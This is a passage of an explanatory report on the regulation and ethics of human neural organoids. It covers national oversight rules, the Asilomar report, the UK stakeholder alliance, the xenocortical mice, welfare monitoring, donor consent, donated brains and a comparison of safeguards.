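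| United States | No federal rules for organoids as such | Collecting cells from donors, or using embryonic cell lines | An animal care committee reviews the project |
| United Kingdom | Outside both human tissue law and embryo law | Taking tissue from a donor, or getting embryonic lines from the national stem cell bank | Home Office licences, with expert scrutiny if the animal's brain might become more "human-like" |
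| Germany | No special rules if grown from reprogrammed cells | Using embryonic cell lines, which requires a federal licence | Approval under animal welfare law |

In Lius's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Hank Greely explains that in the United States one kind of committee protects human subjects and another protects animals, but organoids are neither. Greely also told Undark that an assembloid of 20 organoids could be about the size of a mouse's brain. Any federally funded laboratory needs a committee's approval for an experiment that might hurt a mouse, but it might not need anyone's approval to experiment on that assembloid.

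Privately funded research can face even less oversight. The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research, and the separate policy that does cover them applies to federally funded work. A company that used reprogrammed cells and its own money could implant organoids in mice with very little outside review. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies nevertheless found existing oversight adequate for the time being, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Facing Ethically Controversial Questions on Brain Research*. The committee added that animal committees might soon need more expertise in behaviour. It had been told to report findings and make no recommendations.

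In Germany, laboratories may use embryonic cell lines only if the lines existed before May 2007, and a federal institute has to license each project. An organoid grown from skin cells needs no such licence, even if it is identical to one grown from embryonic cells in every way that might affect whether it can feel. These rules make sense as protection for embryos, but they don't protect organoids.

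Protecting organoids for their own sake would be difficult in Germany. The constitution guarantees freedom of science, which lawmakers can restrict only to protect something else of constitutional rank. Animal protection has that rank, but organoid protection does not. One legal scholar cited by Pichl and colleagues concludes that giving organoids the protection animals have would require a constitutional amendment. The German national academy, the Leopoldina, considers the present law sufficient for the short and medium term because it assumes that organoids will not become conscious in the foreseeable future.

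China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for organoids. Its ethics guidelines of April 2025 call for specialised committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and monitoring for signs of consciousness by several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. The guidelines set no numerical limits, so laboratories can't yet use them to determine how much human tissue in an animal is too much.

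### The Asilomar report and the UK alliance

In November 2025, Greely and Sergiu Pasca convened a meeting of 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers at Asilomar in California, where scientists had agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering in 1975. The report of the Asilomar Conference, published on 3 September 2026, argues that nobody monitors the whole field. University boards review one project at a time, professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, and national academies produce reports only when someone pays for them.

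The report recommends an international system with authority shared among regions, a plan for regular revision, and funding committed for five to ten years. Patients and their advocates would help run it. The system would monitor publications and conference talks for new capabilities, train review board members, and advise researchers on donor consent, transplants and when to seek specialised review. Funders and journals could require proof of ethics review, the closest the proposals come to enforcement.

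The participants agreed widely, partly because they left the hardest decisions for later. The report names no feature of an organoid that should trigger review and no experiment that researchers should avoid. The organisers have outlined a further two- to three-year process to produce a working draft of guidelines. Montojo (2026) says in *From Principles to Practice* that the Dana Foundation, which helped fund the meeting, will now help turn the meeting's principles into practical guidance. The field changes quickly, and Pasca's own group published the xenocortical mice, described below, 13 days after the report came out.

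Britain may get guidance sooner. Participants at a meeting described by the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) agreed to set up an alliance to write best-practice guidance for British research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced the alliance on 29 October. The guidance will probably cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of "sentience". The alliance's remit includes organoids combined with animals or computers. Its members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the unit that regulates animal research.

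The alliance cannot make law, and its members' own powers do not cover organoids in a dish. The Health Research Authority, for example, said in May 2026 that the research comes within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue (HRA 2026). The Nuffield report that proposed the alliance said legislation would be premature, because present organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience.

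That report also recommended that the guidance list possible indicators of sentience. Finding one would lead to closer ethical review without automatically halting the project. This is a good design because researchers have less reason to avoid looking for indicators if finding one doesn't automatically end their work. But the alliance will have to choose indicators while the theories behind them are still disputed.

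*Neural Organoids* also recommends that every British institution, including companies, log its organoid projects. Researchers do not currently have to register basic research even with their own universities, so nobody could say how many laboratories keep organoids for more than a year or join brainstem tissue to cortex. A log would cost little and would be useful whatever anyone believes about consciousness. A national register would be more informative, but it would have to be voluntary without new legislation.

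### The xenocortical mice

On 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues in Pasca's group reported in *Nature* that they had made mice whose cortex was mostly human. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, so in earlier transplants the mouse's own cells had already made most of the available connections by the time the human neurons had grown a few millimetres.

The researchers solved this by engineering mice in which most of the cortex and hippocampus never formed. These "apallial" mice had about half the usual amount of brain tissue. They did badly on memory tasks but moved well. Pasca says in WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that nobody could tell by looking at them that so much was missing.

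Soon after birth, some of these mice received four human cortical organoids each. Blood vessels grew into the tissue, and after about three months it made up more than 90% of the cortex's volume, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. Nerve fibres from the graft reached as far as the spinal cord in the neck. The graft was not a normal cortex of either species. It had about 4 million human neurons in place of some 14 million mouse neurons, and they did not form the usual layers.

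The mice with grafts, called "xenocortical", did better than apallial mice on memory tasks and in interactions with other mice. Their spontaneous behaviour fell between that of apallial and ordinary mice. Pasca says the human cells are perhaps restoring some lost functions. Nothing reported so far suggests that the mice gained any human-like ability.

The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that the researchers used the mice for medical research on lack of oxygen around birth, which can cause cerebral palsy. Ordinary mice withstand it well, but the xenocortical mice had trouble walking afterwards. These mice are a better model partly because they are easier to injure in the way a human baby can be, so the scientific benefit is hard to separate from the harm to the animals.

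The researchers ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, to stop before the cells could form a connection that researchers who study human development regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who served unpaid on the study's external ethics board, agrees with the decision. But she asks whether an animal on its way to developing consciousness might already have different interests.

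The grafts had passed Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold, so the missing connection is a better reason for confidence than their age. But stopping at six months addresses only whether the human tissue contributes a new kind of consciousness. The mouse has its own brainstem, which matters most on Birch's view, and it could presumably suffer from the start.

### Why welfare might change as the graft matures

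Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, argues that assessing xenocortical mice once is not enough. An ordinary adult mouse has a fairly stable brain, so what it can feel probably stays the same over several months. The human tissue in a xenocortical mouse is still growing and making connections, which changes the brain considerably, so an assessment made soon after surgery would become outdated.

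Lavazza is concerned that the mouse might suffer more, that it might suffer as much as before but lose its usual ways of showing it, or that it might have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. The second possibility is perhaps the most worrying in practice, because a technician who saw fewer signs of distress would naturally conclude that the mouse was doing well.

The study's behavioural tests do not settle this. Apallial, xenocortical and ordinary mice all withdrew similarly from heat and touch, but withdrawal is largely a spinal reflex, so it is weak evidence of how unpleasant the heat felt. Farahany and Seth, in a separate paper that Lavazza discusses, point out that the study's xenocortical mice spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either of the other groups, and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually treat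 both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety.

If the graft only restored part of what the apallial mice lacked, the xenocortical mice should fall between the other two groups on every measure. Their time spent in the centre fell outside that range. This is weak evidence of distress, because poor coordination could also affect how a mouse explores, and running many tests produces some odd results by chance. But it is a good reason to test the mice again later and see whether the difference grows.

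Farahany and Seth want monitoring at intervals fixed in advance. Without fixed dates, a team in the middle of a promising experiment might put off an inconvenient check. They would also let oversight committees change, pause or stop a study if familiar behaviour became a less reliable sign of distress. To judge distress in that case, a committee would also need measures that depend less on the cortex, such as body weight and stress hormones.

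Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, distinguish the period before a graft joins the host's circuits from the period afterwards. Before integration, the graft and the host's brain work separately, so if the graft were conscious, watching the host animal would reveal nothing about it. After integration, it is unclear whether the graft could be a separate subject at all. Kataoka and colleagues stress that consciousness in a graft is unlikely on present understanding, so the possibility of undetected consciousness is a reason to record from the tissue directly, not a reason to stop transplanting it.

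Lavazza also wants committees to count the harm of producing the mice. The researchers gave them extra food, delayed their weaning and used anaesthesia and pain relief. But they killed most of the littermates that had a normal cortex, so that the apallial pups would face less competition. A reviewer who looked only at the surgery and the tests would miss those deaths. The deaths also weaken the claim that organoids reduce animal use, at least for this type of research.

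### What donors agree to

A donor who agreed to "medical research" ten years ago might now have neurons in a rented computer. British law ties consent for the use of tissue to listed purposes, including research into disorders or the functioning of the human body. Training neurons to navigate a virtual maze for a computing company does not obviously count as such research. But the law stops applying once the tissue has been turned into a cell line, so the company would probably break no rule unless its agreement with the tissue bank forbade this use.

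Most donors in Britain sign a generic consent form covering a wide range of future research. The Medical Research Council advises scientists to consider generic consent because cell lines can last indefinitely and nobody can list every future use. Kataoka and colleagues think generic consent is inadequate for organoids that researchers will put into animals. Many people have moral objections to growing human brain tissue, and many object to mixing humans and animals, so combining the two is doubly sensitive.

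Using donated cells for computing raises a similar problem for different reasons. Donors may object even if they don't believe the tissue feels anything. Some might accept any use of their cells that helps patients but object to a company renting them out. Others regard an organoid grown from their cells as an extension of themselves.

Asking new donors would be easy, since a form could have separate boxes for disease research, transplants into animals and computing. Kataoka and colleagues point out that even if only 5% of donors agreed to transplants, laboratories could still make many organoids, and the same reasoning applies to computing. *Neural Organoids* recommends that consent forms mention uses in "neural organoids and similar models" that people can realistically foresee. Computing is now a foreseeable use, since companies already sell it. But the Nuffield report uses the phrase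 for three-dimensional models and systems built from them, so a strict reading would leave out flat cultures like those that learned Pong. The new British guidance could easily correct this.

Consent is more difficult to obtain for existing cell lines. Tissue banks do not routinely keep information about who the donors were, tracing them would be expensive, and some would not want to hear from a laboratory. Donors may be unable to withdraw consent once researchers have made a cell line. China's guidelines recommend asking donors again when research changes in an unexpected way, which is possible only if someone has stayed in touch with them. For computing, the simplest solution is to start new lines from people who have agreed to that use, since researchers seldom have a scientific need for a particular old line.

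Requiring consent protects the donor. If an organoid could suffer, the donor's consent would not justify treating it carelessly, just as an owner's consent would not justify cruelty to a dog.

### Donated human brains

*Science* reported in May 2026 that the company Bexorg keeps donated human brains metabolically active and uses an anaesthetic as a precaution. Cells in a metabolically active brain are using oxygen and nutrients, but the neurons are not necessarily exchanging signals in the organised way most theories of consciousness require.

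The method has a precedent in a 2019 experiment, in which Nenad Sestan's group at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. Many cells resumed their metabolism, but electrical activity across the whole brain did not return, so "resurrection", the heading under which Hoppe and colleagues discuss the experiment, is too strong. The fluid contained a drug that dampens neural firing, and the researchers were prepared to use anaesthetic and cooling if organised activity appeared.

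Several of the usual reasons for doubting that organoids feel do not apply to a donated brain, which has a brainstem, a full set of regions and decades of experience in a body. The main reasons for confidence that it does not feel are the damage since death and the absence of organised activity, and better preservation might change both. If the aim is to see how drugs affect the cells' metabolism, the neurons may not need to fire. An anaesthetic would then interfere little with the experiment, and it would guard against the most serious mistake, which is experimenting on a brain that can feel.

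Legal treatment again depends on the tissue's origin. British law classes a donated brain as human tissue because it comes from a body, but does not class an organoid that way. American federal rules on human subjects protect only living people, so they don't cover a dead donor's brain. Neither country's rules on human tissue were written to prevent suffering in the tissue.

### Comparing the safeguards

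The available precautions differ a good deal in cost, and each rests on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Measure | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on maturity | Rules out research on later development | Age or structure is a fair guide to possible feeling |
| Monitoring | Staff time and recording equipment | Someone knows which signs to look for |
| Anaesthesia | Suppresses activity that many studies need to measure | Drugs that remove consciousness in people also do so in the tissue |
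| Stopping rule | May waste an experiment that is nearly finished | People can agree on a trigger beforehand |
| Case-by-case review | Delays, and different answers from different committees | Reviewers understand both the tissue and the animal |

Limits are the easiest to enforce, but they depend heavily on what is measured. Suppose a regulator allowed animals' brains to be no more than 10% human. If a xenocortical mouse has lost 14 million of a mouse's usual 68 million neurons and gained 4 million human ones, its brain is about 7% human by neuron count, which is within the limit. Measured by the volume of its cortex, it is more than 90% human. A time limit avoids disputes about measurement, but it would treat a well-connected assembloid the same as a ball of poorly fed cells of the same age.

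Monitoring makes the fewest demands on research, and it could include sequence tests like Melloni and Dehaene's. It does not prevent harm by itself. If a laboratory checks its mice every four weeks, a change for the worse will go unnoticed for two weeks on average, even with a perfect test.

If an experiment must end at the first alarm, frequent checks also make it more likely to end needlessly. With a test that wrongly signals distress 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in six independent checks is about 26%. If the laboratory paused and repeated the test after each alarm, and stopped only if the second result agreed, the chance of stopping because of a false alarm would fall to about 1.5%, assuming the second error is independent of the first. A pause is therefore a better first response than killing the animals, provided that someone treats any obvious distress in the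 meantime.

Anaesthesia suits donated brains better than organoids. Drugs that mimic GABA silenced Trujillo's organoids, so a laboratory that used such drugs throughout would have little network activity left to study. GABA can also excite very young neurons instead of inhibiting them, so the drugs might not work as intended. It makes more sense to reserve anaesthetic for procedures that would hurt an animal, such as cutting, and for disposing of any assembloid complex enough to cause concern.

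Case-by-case review can consider details that a fixed limit ignores. Hoppe and colleagues recommend assessing transplants by six factors that another group had proposed: the proportion of grafted cells, how well they develop and integrate, the host's species, the size of its brain, the site of the graft, and any disease or damage. The xenocortical mice would raise concern about the proportion of grafted cells and their development and integration, and perhaps about the graft site, but much less about species and brain size. A pig or a monkey would raise more concern on those last two factors and would live longer, giving the human cells more time to mature. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute told WYSO that the ethical problems would then become much more serious.

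The quality of such review depends on the committee. British decision-makers told the Nuffield Council that they do not always feel confident about organoid research, and many private companies have no established ethics committee. Britain's guidance on human material in animals dates from 2011 and does not mention organoids. It calls for expert scrutiny of experiments that might make an animal's brain more "human-like" but does not define the term. A committee could reasonably decide either way on whether the term covers a mouse that has a cortex of nearly all human tissue but still behaves like a mouse.
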